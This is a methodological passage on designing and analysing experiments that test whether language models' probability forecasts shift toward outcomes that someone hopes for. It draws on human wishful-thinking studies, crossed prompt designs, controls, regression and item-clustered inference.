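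Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, gave each of 145 Oxford students the role of either the farmer or the baker in the wheat example. All saw the same charts of past prices and predicted the price on a later day. Farmers earned more if the price was high, bakers earned more if it was low, and both earned a bonus for accuracy. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. If the two roles moved predictions by equal amounts in opposite directions, each moved them by £226, or just under 2% of the scale.

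A third design attaches a threat to one of two patterns. In the first experiment in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), 60 participants briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks a left tilt led to a mild electric shock a third of the time, whatever the participant answered, and in others a right tilt did. Everyone experienced both arrangements, so a habit of answering "left" could not create an effect.

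The participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. They also stated their confidence, and on average gave a probability of 48.6% to having seen a dangerous pattern, when the true rate was 50%. In the response model, this is a desirability shift of about 0.014. In three further experiments, where the threat was losing money instead of a shock, the gaps in accuracy were between 4 and 17 percentage points.

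Some of these results are less secure than others. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study failed to replicate Mayraz's finding and found pessimism instead. Their own effect reversed when they described the payments as gains rather than losses. Among 600 participants, accuracy was about 14 points higher for the good pattern when the bad one meant losing money, but about 5 points lower when the good one meant winning money.

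One possible reason is hedging. Someone who will be paid if the price is high can predict a low price, so that they collect the accuracy bonus if the price is low. Thirteen of Mayraz's students admitted to hedging, and including them reduces the difference from £452 to £390. A prompt that promises a character money both for an outcome and for an accurate forecast gives a model the same reason to hedge, so the experimenter should leave out the payment for accuracy.

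### Asking for a probability rather than a prediction

Desire affects people's predictions more than their stated probabilities. Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments on games of chance and found that making an outcome desirable multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26, enough to raise the share of people who predict it from 50% to 69%. When people instead stated a probability or their confidence, the average effect was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations). In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995), for example, people who estimated the chance of drawing a colour from a grid or a jar gave no higher numbers when the draw meant a gain than when it meant a loss. For events outside games of chance, five samples showed a small effect on likelihood judgments (0.20 standard deviations).

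Windschitl and colleagues suggest that people often assess the chances realistically but still guess the outcome they want. In their first card experiment, the effect of preference on guesses was largest when half the cards carried each mark. The effect nearly disappeared for trivia questions that the students knew a little about, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder. On these questions, the students chose the designated answer 57.9% of the time when it would earn them a dollar and 52.3% when it would cost them one. On questions where they could only guess, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp, the figures were 48.3% and 30.8%.

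The students' later probability estimates for the same trivia answers showed no effect, but this is weak evidence because the questionnaire no longer mentioned the payments. Guessing is probably not the whole explanation. *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 147 people. Participants needed less evidence to predict a colour they wanted, and they also more readily interpreted the evidence as favouring it.

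The difference does not come only from offering two answers instead of a scale. Park and colleagues tossed a coin to assign each of 269 students to the red or the white basketball team and promised a candy bar if that team won. The students watched most of a close game and then chose between the same two teams, but half of them answered a question about who would win and half a question about who was more likely to win:

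| Question | Chose red when assigned to red | Chose red when assigned to white |
|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Which team is more likely to win? | 70.5% | 68.9% |

Desirability bias also affects likelihood judgments. In a later experiment about an endurance race, 67.6% of the participants said their own athlete was more likely to win, compared with 82.4% who predicted that their athlete would win. The type of question mattered only for those assigned to the athlete who was behind. For the others, the evidence favored the athlete they wanted to win.

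If a language model breaks ties in favour of the outcome someone wants, a tiny preference for that outcome could look very large. For example, a model might give each of two teams a 0.50 probability of winning, whichever team someone supports, but always break the tie in favour of the supported team. When the supporter switches from Northfield to the other team, the model's share of "yes" replies to "Will Northfield win?" would fall from 100% to 0%.

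The main measure should be a stated probability, so the experimenter should ask the model "What is the probability that…?" rather than "What do you predict?" Yes/no predictions are also worth collecting, because users ask for them, but the experimenter should report them separately. In some items, the wanted outcome should be the less likely one.

### Crossing the wish with the question

The basic experiment varies two things: which outcome someone wants and which outcome the question is about. A prompt might read:

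> Northfield plays Easton on Saturday, and the match cannot end in a draw. Easton has won more games this season, but Northfield is playing at home. Rosa has no connection with either club. A coin toss gave her a ticket that pays $500 if **Northfield** wins. What is the probability that **Northfield** wins? Answer with a whole number from 0 to 100.

Replacing one or both of the team names in bold with "Easton" gives four versions. Let E be a win for Northfield, so that not-E is a win for Easton. If the model's belief in E is *p* = 0.40, its answering pull is *a* = 0.06 and its desirability shift is *d* = 0.05, the response model gives these answers:

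| Rosa's ticket pays if | "Northfield wins" (E) | "Easton wins" (not-E) |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield wins (E wanted) | *p* + *a* + *d* = 0.51 | 1 − *p* + *a* − *d* = 0.61 |
| Easton wins (not-E wanted) | *p* + *a* − *d* = 0.41 | 1 − *p* + *a* + *d* = 0.71 |

Moving the ticket from Easton to Northfield raises the answer about Northfield by 2*d* and lowers the answer about Easton by 2*d*. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 4*d*, so the desirability shift is a quarter of that difference:

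*d* = ¼ × [(*r*(E) with E wanted − *r*(E) with not-E wanted) − (*r*(not-E) with E wanted − *r*(not-E) with not-E wanted)]

With the answers in the table, this is ¼ × [(0.51 − 0.41) − (0.61 − 0.71)] = ¼ × 0.20 = 0.05.

An experimenter who asked only about the wanted event would get 0.51 for Northfield. Even if the experimenter knew that the undistorted probability was 0.40, they would measure an effect of 0.11, more than twice the real one, because that figure includes the answering pull. The crossed design cancels both the belief and the effect of the word "wins", as the earlier comparison of the two teams' supporters did.

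Asking about both teams is useful because the two wishes might differ in more than their direction. The answering pull is the same in 0.51 and 0.41, so half the difference between those two answers gives 0.05, but this assumes that neither wish also raises or lowers every number the model gives. In an item about a patient, for instance, hoping against recovery is startling and could change the answers in other ways.

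Take a model with no answering pull and no desirability shift, whose answers all rise by 0.04 when the ticket is on Northfield and stay the same when it is on Easton:

| Rosa's ticket pays if | "Northfield wins" | "Easton wins" |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield wins | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Easton wins | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The question about Northfield alone gives a false desirability shift of (0.44 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.02. The question about Easton alone gives (0.60 − 0.64) / 2 = −0.02. The full formula averages the two and correctly gives zero.

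### A stated wish can raise every number

Many experiments compare a prompt that contains a wish with one that doesn't, without ever reversing the wish. Asking about both outcomes is then essential. Suppose a model gives Northfield a probability of 0.40 when the prompt mentions no ticket and 0.44 when Rosa has a ticket on Northfield. This looks like wishful thinking, but the answer about Easton may have risen as well:

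| Version | "Northfield wins" | "Easton wins" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ticket on Northfield, every number rises | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| Ticket on Northfield, desirability shift | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Half the difference between the two changes gives the desirability shift, which is (0.04 − 0.04) / 2 = 0 in the second row and (0.04 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.04 in the third. Half the sum of the changes gives the general rise, which is 0.04 in the second row and 0 in the third.

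Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, attributed a similar rise in people's estimates to excitement about the stakes, but de Molière and Harris could not replicate the results in 2016. A language model's answers could also rise because the prompt is longer or mentions a dollar amount. A good neutral control therefore keeps the sentence and removes only the preference, by saying that the ticket pays $500 whichever team wins. A second control that leaves Rosa out shows the effect of the sentence itself.

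The neutral control also shows how much of an effect comes from wanted outcomes and how much from unwanted ones. In the card experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, predictions rose by 18.7 points when a mark earned a dollar and fell by 12.0 points when it cost one. The formula for *d* averages the two shifts, so a result of 0.05 could mean a shift of 0.05 in each direction, or a rise of 0.10 for wanted outcomes and no change for unwanted ones. Distinguishing these cases requires the neutral answers.

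### Separating the wish from the attention it attracts

The crossed design does not separate wanting an outcome from paying more attention to it. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007), in *Predicting World Cup results*, promised football fans money if a randomly chosen team won its next game. Those fans gave the team a higher probability of winning than did fans whose money depended on its opponent. In a follow-up, the researchers promised no money and only told people that a team was "of special interest". The effect was about the same size, so the first result may have come from drawing attention to the team rather than from making people want it to win.

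Rosa's ticket has the same problem, because it names the team she wants to win. A model that ignores her wishes, but adds 0.05 to the probability for the team named on the ticket and subtracts 0.05 from the other team's, would give the answers in the first table: 0.51, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.71. The formula would then give a desirability shift of 0.05, although the true shift is zero.

The solution is to add tickets that cost Rosa money. "She must pay $500 if Easton wins" makes her want Northfield to win while naming Easton. The answers to "What is the probability that Northfield wins?" then differ between the two models:

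| Rosa's ticket | Wanted winner | Desirability shift of 0.05 | Named team favoured by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays her if Northfield wins | Northfield | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Costs her if Easton wins | Northfield | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Pays her if Easton wins | Easton | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Costs her if Northfield wins | Easton | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Averaging the two tickets for each wanted winner gives 0.51 and 0.41 in the first model but 0.46 and 0.46 in the second. The card experiments already had this control. A mark that cost a dollar stood out as much as one that earned a dollar, yet students predicted it less often than a mark worth nothing. Attention alone cannot explain that difference.

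Another reason to include both kinds of ticket is that gains and losses had opposite effects in the last experiment by Engelmann and colleagues. Comparing the two requires care because attention to the named team increases the apparent effect of a ticket that pays and reduces that of a ticket that costs money. A model could therefore seem to respond more to gains when it is only responding to the team's name. A version that calls one team "of special interest" and mentions no ticket measures the attention effect directly.

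### Whose preference it is

Rosa is a third party, so the model is not speaking for her or to her, and a coin toss decided what she wants. Her wish therefore gives the model no reason to change its estimate, which makes the result easy to interpret. The drawback is that a model unaffected by Rosa's preference may still be swayed by the preference of someone it is speaking for or to.

The prompt can instead tell the model to play Rosa and give her estimate. Yongsatianchot and Marsella gave their models characters this way. Role-play makes the stakes more vivid, but the model may raise the estimate because a hopeful character would give a higher one. If the shift appears when the model plays Rosa and disappears when it gives its own estimate about her match, the experimenter has probably measured how the model portrays a hopeful person rather than a bias in its forecasting.

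For most practical purposes, the important preference is the user's, as when the user writes, "I have a ticket that pays me $500 if Northfield wins." Only this version tests whether a model tells users what they hope to hear. If *d* is 0.05 for the user's ticket and zero for Rosa's, the effect depends on the ticket belonging to the user.

A user's stake can also make a model's estimates more pessimistic. Park and colleagues mention research in which people become more pessimistic when too much optimism would do more harm than too much pessimism. A model that advises a patient might overstate the chance of a relapse to encourage caution, which would make *d* negative. This motive stays small when the stakes are modest and call for no decision, as with a raffle ticket.

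The last option is to give the model a stake of its own, for instance by telling it that it will receive a reward if Northfield wins. This comes closest to the experiments on people, who actually received the candy bar or the shock. But the model may not want the reward or believe it is real. A positive result would therefore be informative, while a result of zero could mean either that the model resists wishful thinking or that it had no preference for Northfield winning.

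### Keeping everything else the same

Mayraz's farmers and bakers saw identical charts. Prompts should likewise share identical background text, which the experimenter can confirm by comparing the files automatically. Rosa's preference must also provide no evidence about the outcome, which is why a coin toss decided her ticket. If the prompt instead said "Rosa, a lifelong Northfield supporter, has bet $500 on her team", it would suggest that someone who knows the club likes its chances.

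The role should not require the model to argue for one side. Mayraz discusses a study of pre-trial bargaining in which people who played the plaintiff expected a larger award than people who played the defendant. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could memory, since each side may have concentrated on its own best arguments while preparing. A model told to act as a team's coach or a company's lawyer could likewise give a biased estimate because it concentrated on the arguments for its side.

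The evidence should leave room for judgment. In the shock experiment, the gap in accuracy was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Mayraz's effect was also larger for charts the students were less certain about. The example therefore gives two facts that point in different directions, instead of a probability that the model could repeat, as it could with the urn.

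**Order and labels** should be balanced whenever they could correlate with the preference. If the ticket always "pays $500 if Northfield wins and nothing if Easton wins", the wanted team always comes first, and a bias toward the first-named team will look like a desirability effect. Half the prompts should start with the result that pays nothing. The home advantage and the better record should also switch between Northfield and Easton, in case the model associates one name with stronger teams. Windschitl and colleagues similarly balanced their cards. They gave each critical mark all three of its values equally often across students and balanced which option appeared on the left.

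An estimate of *d* that changes with the arrangement is a warning sign. If *d* is +0.06 when the wanted team comes first and −0.02 when it comes second, the balanced average is +0.02, and the remaining 0.04 of the first estimate comes from the order. An experimenter who used only the first arrangement would report an effect three times too large.

The position of the wish also matters. In the card and trivia experiments, students learned what they stood to gain before they saw the evidence, so the wish could affect how they read it. In the example prompt, the evidence comes first. Either order is legitimate, but the experimenter has to use the same order in every version or run both orders for every wish.

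Separate conversations prevent one answer from influencing the next. Each of Mayraz's sessions contained only farmers or only bakers. Engelmann and colleagues instead compared each person with themselves, which removes differences between people but lets earlier trials affect later ones. An experiment on a language model can avoid both problems, because the same model can answer every version in a fresh conversation with its memory features switched off. An effect that appears in separate conversations but vanishes in a shared one suggests that the model can identify the wish as irrelevant when it can compare the versions.

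Researchers should also send the prompts in random order. Mayraz randomised the order of the sessions so that neither role would consistently fall at one time of day. With a commercial model, the provider might change something halfway through the study, and if all the prompts with a Northfield ticket were sent first, the change would look like an effect of the ticket.

Each item needs ten prompts, because there are four tickets (paying or costing money, on either team) and one neutral ticket, each with two questions. Reversing the order in which the teams appear doubles this to 20. With 40 items and three repetitions, the study needs 2,400 calls. If that is too many, the experimenter should reduce the repetitions before dropping the reversed wish or the second question.

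### Checking that the model understood the wish

Experiments on people routinely check that participants adopted the intended preference. Park and colleagues asked their basketball viewers which team they hoped would win, on a scale from 1 (definitely red) to 5 (definitely white). Those assigned to white averaged 4.21, and those assigned to red averaged 1.70. In the first race experiment, 17 of 331 participants could not recall which athlete was theirs. In a later one, the researchers excluded 126 of 480 participants for failing a stricter check that also covered details of the race. Engelmann and colleagues used a quiz at the start of their online experiments and a reminder before each trial.

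A model reading a short prompt has less to remember, but it can still misread who benefits, especially when the ticket costs money or the sentence contains "not". To check this, the experimenter can ask "Which result would leave Rosa better off?" right after the model has given its probability, when the question can no longer affect the number. For the neutral ticket, the correct answer is "neither".

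A real effect looks smaller when the model misunderstands which outcome is wanted. If the model reverses the wish in a share *e* of its answers, the estimate shrinks from the true shift *d* to (1 − 2*e*) × *d*. With a true shift of 0.05 and *e* = 0.20, the estimate is 0.03. If the model overlooks the wish in those answers instead, the estimate is 0.04. A result of zero is weak evidence against an effect until the check shows that the model nearly always identified the wanted outcome correctly.

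The best time to find these errors is in a pilot, when the experimenter can still reword the ticket. Removing only the failed answers from the main study can unbalance the design, because difficult items may then remain in one version but not another. Dropping a troublesome item from every version is safer.

Passing the check shows that the model understood Rosa's interest, but not that the model itself wanted anything. Understanding is enough when the ticket belongs to Rosa or the user, because the question is whether information about someone's preference changes the estimate. When the stake is supposed to be the model's own, its stated preference for a Northfield win may only repeat the prompt.

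### The limit of an assigned preference

A model may also favour some outcomes by default. Its training might, for example, make it lean towards patients recovering or peace talks succeeding. The crossed design cannot detect such a preference. If the preference always adds 0.05 to the probability of recovery and subtracts 0.05 from that of its complement, it has the same effect on the estimates as a belief that is 0.05 higher, so the formula for *d* removes it along with the belief.

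A model could therefore ignore every ticket and still be too optimistic about patients, or follow the tickets closely and have no default preference. Assigning a preference tests how a model responds to stated stakes, which is the right test for cases where a user mentions their hopes in a prompt. A default preference is much harder to test because the experimenter cannot switch it off or reverse it. The experimenter can only compare good events with bad ones, and any difference in how well the model knows their true frequencies can be mistaken for a preference.

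## Analysing the answers

The experimenter has to choose a scale, estimate the effect and work out how uncertain the estimate is. A wrong choice at any step can create a false desirability effect or hide a real one.

### Percentage points or log-odds

So far the response model has added its terms as probabilities, which fails near 0 and 1. The alternative is to add them as *log-odds*. The odds of an event are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number: 0 for a probability of 0.50, 2.20 for 0.90 and −2.20 for 0.10. With "logit" as the name of this conversion, the response model becomes

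logit(*r*) = logit(*p*) + *A* + *s* × *D* + *W*

The capital letters stand for the same influences as before, in log-odds. However large they are, the reported probability stays between 0 and 1.

On this scale, a constant answering pull shifts different probabilities by different amounts. If *A* is 0.5 and the belief is 0.50, the model reports 0.62 for both the event and its complement, which sum to about 1.24. If the belief is 0.90, it reports 0.94 for the event and 0.15 for its complement, which sum to 1.09.

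Measuring the pull on the wrong scale can create a false difference between groups of events. Suppose the model's belief is 0.50 for the good events in a study and 0.90 for the bad ones. A pull of 0.5 in log-odds raises the estimates for good events by 12 percentage points and for bad events by only 4, so the model looks optimistic when the changes are compared in points. If the pull is instead a constant five points, it raises 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.90 to 0.95. These are changes of 0.20 and 0.75 in log-odds, so comparing them on that scale creates a false difference in the opposite direction.

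The crossed design largely avoids this problem. A model with no preference gives the same answer to a question regardless of who hopes for which outcome, so the estimated desirability shift is zero on both the probability and log-odds scales. The size of a real effect still depends on the scale. For example, a shift of 0.2 in log-odds is about five percentage points at a starting probability of 0.50 but less than two at 0.90.

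Buchanan and Foster (2026) provide some evidence on which scale suits language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by answering "A" or "B". Each pair appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. For the seven open models, they read the log-odds of "A" directly. Half the sum of the two readings measures the effect of position, and half their difference measures the preference for one portfolio over the other.

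If position added a constant amount in log-odds, its effect would be the same for easy and hard choices. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was nearly constant, averaging 0.56 and differing by about 0.07 between choices of different difficulty. For Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 0.79 and differed by 0.90. For Qwen3 8B, the sign depended on which portfolios were in the sample, with +0.30 in one set and about −0.99 in others.

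Neither percentage points nor log-odds are the correct scale by default, and stated percentages may behave differently from choices between letters. Percentage points are easier to understand and work well when most answers lie between 30% and 70%, where the two scales nearly agree. Log-odds are better for token probabilities, for items with a wide range of probabilities and for comparisons between common and rare events. The experimenter can plot each pair's excess against the model's belief on both scales and prefer the scale on which the plot is flatter. If the conclusion depends on the scale, the report should give both results.

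Answers of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) moved such answers to 0.5% and 99.5% before converting them. An answer of 100 then has log-odds of 5.3, but would have 6.9 with a limit of 99.9%. Even with the first limit, a change from 99 to 100 counts about as much as a change from 50 to 67. The experimenter should fix the limit in advance and check whether a different one changes the result.

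### A regression for the crossed design

A regression estimates all the influences at once. Take the match between Northfield and Easton, which cannot end in a draw, and ask for the probability that Northfield "wins", "does not lose", "loses" or "does not win". Ask each question once with Rosa hoping for Northfield and once with Rosa hoping for Easton. The regression for these eight prompts is

*y* = *c* + *b*ᵢ*Q* + *dS* + *wV* + *nN* + *h*₁(*S* × *Q*) + *h*₂(*S* × *N*) + *h*₃(*S* × *V*) + error

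- *y* is the reported probability of the outcome in the question, in points or log-odds.
- *Q* is +1 if that outcome is a Northfield win and −1 if it is a Northfield loss.
- *S* is +1 if Rosa wants the outcome in the question and −1 if she wants the other one.
- *V* is +1 if the question uses the favourable word ("win") and −1 if it uses "lose".
- *N* is +½ if the question contains "not" and −½ if it doesn't.

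The coefficient *d* is the desirability effect. The constant *c* contains the answering pull, and *b*ᵢ contains the model's belief about item *i*. Each item needs its own *b*ᵢ, not just its own constant, because a belief of 0.70 raises the answer about the event and lowers the answer about its complement.

The three *interactions* show whether the desirability effect depends on the question. To see what they mean, take each question separately and halve the difference between the answer when Rosa wants the outcome and the answer when she doesn't. This gives four estimates of the effect, and *d* is their average. Four imaginary models might give these results:

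| Question | Steady effect | Only with "not" | Only with "win" | One wish raises every number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wins" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "does not lose" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| "loses" | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| "does not win" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| **Average (*d*)** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | none | *h*₂ = 0.10 | *h*₃ = 0.05 | *h*₁ = 0.02 |

The first three models have the same *d*, but only the first shows a general desirability effect. In the second, the wish may be changing how the model reads a difficult question. The third may be responding to the word "wins", which appears in both the question and Rosa's ticket. The fourth has no desirability effect, and its *h*₁ shows that hoping for Northfield raises all the estimates slightly more than hoping for Easton does.

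Interactions are harder to estimate than the main effect. With this coding, random variation between answers gives *h*₂ a standard error twice that of *d*, so a small study can miss a large dependence on "not". An interaction can also come from the choice of scale, because a shift that is constant in log-odds varies in percentage points. The full design needs further terms for the order of the teams and for whether the ticket names the team in the question.

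### Why items are the unit of inference

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), the revised version of the dilemma study described earlier, analyses 1.35 million calls but counts them as evidence from at most 18 dilemmas. Huang calculates intervals using a *bootstrap* clustered by item. Each of 20,000 draws selects dilemmas at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and Huang recalculates the result for each draw. The middle 95% of these results form the interval.

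Asking the model about the same dilemma again reveals little about how it would answer a new one. When Huang repeated a moral rating question, all the answers were identical in 40% of cases, even though the settings allowed random variation.

Suppose an experiment has 40 items and 48 calls for each. The true desirability shift varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.07, and single answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10. Collecting ten times as many calls hardly improves the estimate, while doubling the number of items helps considerably:

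| Items | Calls per item | Total calls | Standard error of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1,920 | 0.0113 |
| 40 | 480 | 19,200 | 0.0111 |
| 80 | 48 | 3,840 | 0.0080 |

An experimenter who treated the 1,920 calls as independent would get a standard error of about 0.003, a quarter of the correct value.

The simplest valid analysis is to calculate one value of *d* for each item, then take the mean of those values and its confidence interval. With few items, a *t* interval is safer than the basic bootstrap. In Huang's simulations with 18 dilemmas, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average, and only 63% in the worst case. The *t* interval did so about 93% of the time.

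A regression can do the same job if it lets the desirability effect vary between items (a *random slope*). Cho and Koshiyama gave each scenario its own constant (a *random intercept*) when they compared small and large models. That accounts for some scenarios scoring higher or lower overall, but a test of desirability also has to account for desirability having a larger effect in some scenarios than in others.

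Near-copies do not count as separate items. Twenty items about matches that differ only in the teams' names may share the same quirk of wording, so the analysis should resample them as one group.

### When the answers leave no room for bias

A model can appear unbiased because its answers are already firm. Huang separates a model's susceptibility to a frame from its decisiveness with a fit that has two parameters. It uses two versions of a question, one in which the wording or position favours a course of action and one in which it favours the alternative. The probabilities of choosing the course of action are

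*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*) / *s*) and *p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*) / *s*)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. The stance *θ* comes from the model's separate moral ratings. It runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when the model is at a tie. *Susceptibility*, *m*, is the distance that the frame moves the stance. *Decisiveness*, *s*, is the width of the region in which the model wavers, so a decisive model has a small *s*.

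With *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.05, the frame matters greatly at a tie and hardly at all for a firm view:

| Stance | Frame in favour | Frame against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

If every item had a stance of 0.5, the experimenter would find no bias in a model whose answers nearly reverse at a tie. This is *saturation*, where the answers are so close to 0 or 1 that the frame cannot visibly move them. Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern in portfolio choices. Position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was better in every respect, 14% when one offered a higher return at higher risk, and 42% when the two were about equally attractive to the model.

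The fit helps to interpret averages near zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, which was rarely close to a tie, it suggests a large pull towards the word "no" and another large pull, in the opposite direction, towards the first option. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed little bias. The paper calls this model "genuinely robust", but the supplement correctly withdraws part of that claim, because the interval for *m* runs from −0.12 to +0.09.

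If few items are near a tie, the fit can show the direction of a pull but not its size. It also assumes that the frame moves the stance equally in both directions and that the separate ratings measure the stance fairly.

The experimenter can adapt this method to yes/no forecasts by replacing the moral stance with the probability the model states in the neutral version, collected in separate calls, and replacing the frame with Rosa's wish.

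### Refusals, answers of 50 and ceilings

**Refusals** are a problem when they depend on the condition. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about the two veterinary dilemmas with reasoning off, but none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. Using every available answer to compare the two settings would therefore mean comparing different sets of items. In a desirability study, a model might refuse to estimate a patient's chance of dying only when someone hopes the patient will die.

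Dropping an affected item from every version keeps the design balanced. The experimenter can also replace missing answers with 0 or 100, whichever most weakens the result. If the remaining answers average 0.50, this can change *d* by 0.01 when 2% of the answers are missing from every version, and by 0.05 when 10% are missing. A change of 0.05 may be as large as the effect itself.

Jhang applied this test to a difference between two answer formats in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across the 89 complete scenarios, the difference was 1.64 points, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.24. Adding the one incomplete scenario with worst-case answers reduced the difference to 1.14, with an interval from −0.79 to 3.18.

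**An answer of exactly 50** can be an honest estimate or a way of not answering. Cho and Koshiyama leave these answers out of their main analysis because the rate of refusals, as they define them, ranges from 2% to 30% across models. They report that leaving them out changed most models' scores by less than half a point.

Answers of 50 could matter more in a study of small effects. Suppose a model gives eight answers of 50 and two of 55 for a wanted outcome, and eight of 50 and two of 45 for an unwanted one. The averages are 51 and 49, so the desirability shift is one point. Without the 50s, it is five points. The main analysis should therefore keep the 50s, and a second analysis should leave them out. The experimenter should also compare how often 50 occurs in each version.

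**Rounding** to multiples of 5 distorts averages less than single answers. If the underlying estimates are spread evenly between the multiples, a true shift of two points still moves the average by two, although the median may not move. Using an unusual scale to avoid rounding is a poor remedy. Jhang asked four models for probabilities with a known correct value, and their average error was 7 to 8 points larger on a scale from 0 to 13 than on one from 0 to 100.

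**Ceilings** hide effects in stated probabilities, as saturation does in choices. Suppose a model's belief is 0.97, the answering pull is 0.05 and desirability shifts the answer by 0.05 in either direction. The answer should be 1.07 when the outcome is wanted and 0.97 when it isn't. Because a probability can't exceed 1.00, the estimated shift, which is half the difference between the two answers, is only 0.015. The answers to the complementary question stay within range and give the correct 0.05, so desirability falsely appears to interact with the question's polarity. Items with moderate probabilities avoid this problem. Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios for which a reasonable estimate lies between 20% and 80%.

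### Claiming that there is no effect

A result that does not differ significantly from zero does not show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. To claim that an effect is absent, the experimenter must first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as two points. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −2 and +2 points.

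Suppose *d* is 0.5 points. With the 40 items in the earlier example, the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to +2.4 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 80 items it runs from −0.8 to +1.8, and the experimenter can say that any desirability effect averages less than two points for items of this kind.

The threshold should depend on how people will use the forecasts. In the tutoring example, even two points may be too many if many students are close to the cut-off. The threshold should also be set before anyone sees the interval, because otherwise it could be chosen to fit the result.

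Jhang set such thresholds in advance, at five points for most probability measures. Of 45 planned tests, 33 found no significant difference, which the paper correctly does not treat as evidence of equivalence. Eleven effects passed the checks for missing data, but only one clearly exceeded its threshold. A report should therefore state both whether an effect is distinguishable from zero and whether it is large enough to matter.

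### Whether averaging removes the artifacts

Averaging over different forms of a question cancels an artifact only if the artifact shifts the estimate in opposite directions across the forms. A pull toward yes or no does this when the questions ask about an event and its complement. If the pull is constant in log-odds, the average should also be taken in log-odds, but averaging the probabilities instead usually causes only a small error. For example, with a belief of 0.90 and a pull of 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.89.

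Huang's results suggest that this kind of averaging works. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions correlated at 0.87 with the average of the opposite yes/no forms. Averaging does not help with a desirability shift, however. If the same person hopes for the same outcome in all ten rewordings of a question, averaging the answers only gives a more precise estimate of the biased answer.

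Jhang directly tested a different method, asking for several estimates in one reply. Four models were given pairs of problems that stated the same facts, once as success rates and once as failure rates. They were also given problems that required Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. All the problems had a correct numerical answer.

| What the prompt requested | Gap between the two frames (points) | Error on Bayes problems (points) |
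|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.22 | 5.05 |
| Written arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.04 | 10.51 |

Asking the models for several estimates almost removed the framing gap but made their answers to the Bayes problems less accurate. Asking them to weight their estimates made both results worse, mainly because the request changed the estimates themselves. Ignoring the weights and taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the gap only from 4.04 to 4.11.

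These estimates also come from a single reply, so each can depend on the ones before it. They do not replace separate questions about an event and its complement.

### Whether written reasoning removes them

Written arithmetic eliminated the framing gap in Jhang's problems because the models could calculate the answer. A forecast about an exam or a match can't be calculated this way, and reasoning is less reliable for such forecasts.

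Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The pull of the first position grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth:

| Model | Position pull without reasoning | Position pull with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Part of this growth could only reflect firmer answers, since a higher return also had a larger effect on the log-odds. Dividing the position pull by that effect shows roughly how much extra return the first position is worth. This figure rose from 4.5 to 14.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in magnitude for the other three models, so firmer answers do not explain the whole change. The reversal for Qwen3 8B is less certain, because its sign already depended on the choice of portfolios.

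Larger models gave better results in Huang's study. Reasoning at its maximum setting reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not remove the pull of the word "no".

Reasoning can also make a bias less visible without weakening it at a tie. Reasoning reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's susceptibility by 59%, but the model became more decisive by about the same proportion. The ratio *m* / *s* went from −1.11 to −1.21, which implies that the gap between the two versions at a tie went from about −0.50 to −0.54. The bias affected fewer dilemmas but was just as strong in the closest ones. An experimenter studying forecasts made with reasoning should measure the artifacts with the same reasoning setting.

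### From pattern to explanation

The explanations below are starting points, since two artifacts can occur together.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both complements are raised, with or without a wish | Answering pull (yes-bias) | Reword the complement and measure the pull again |
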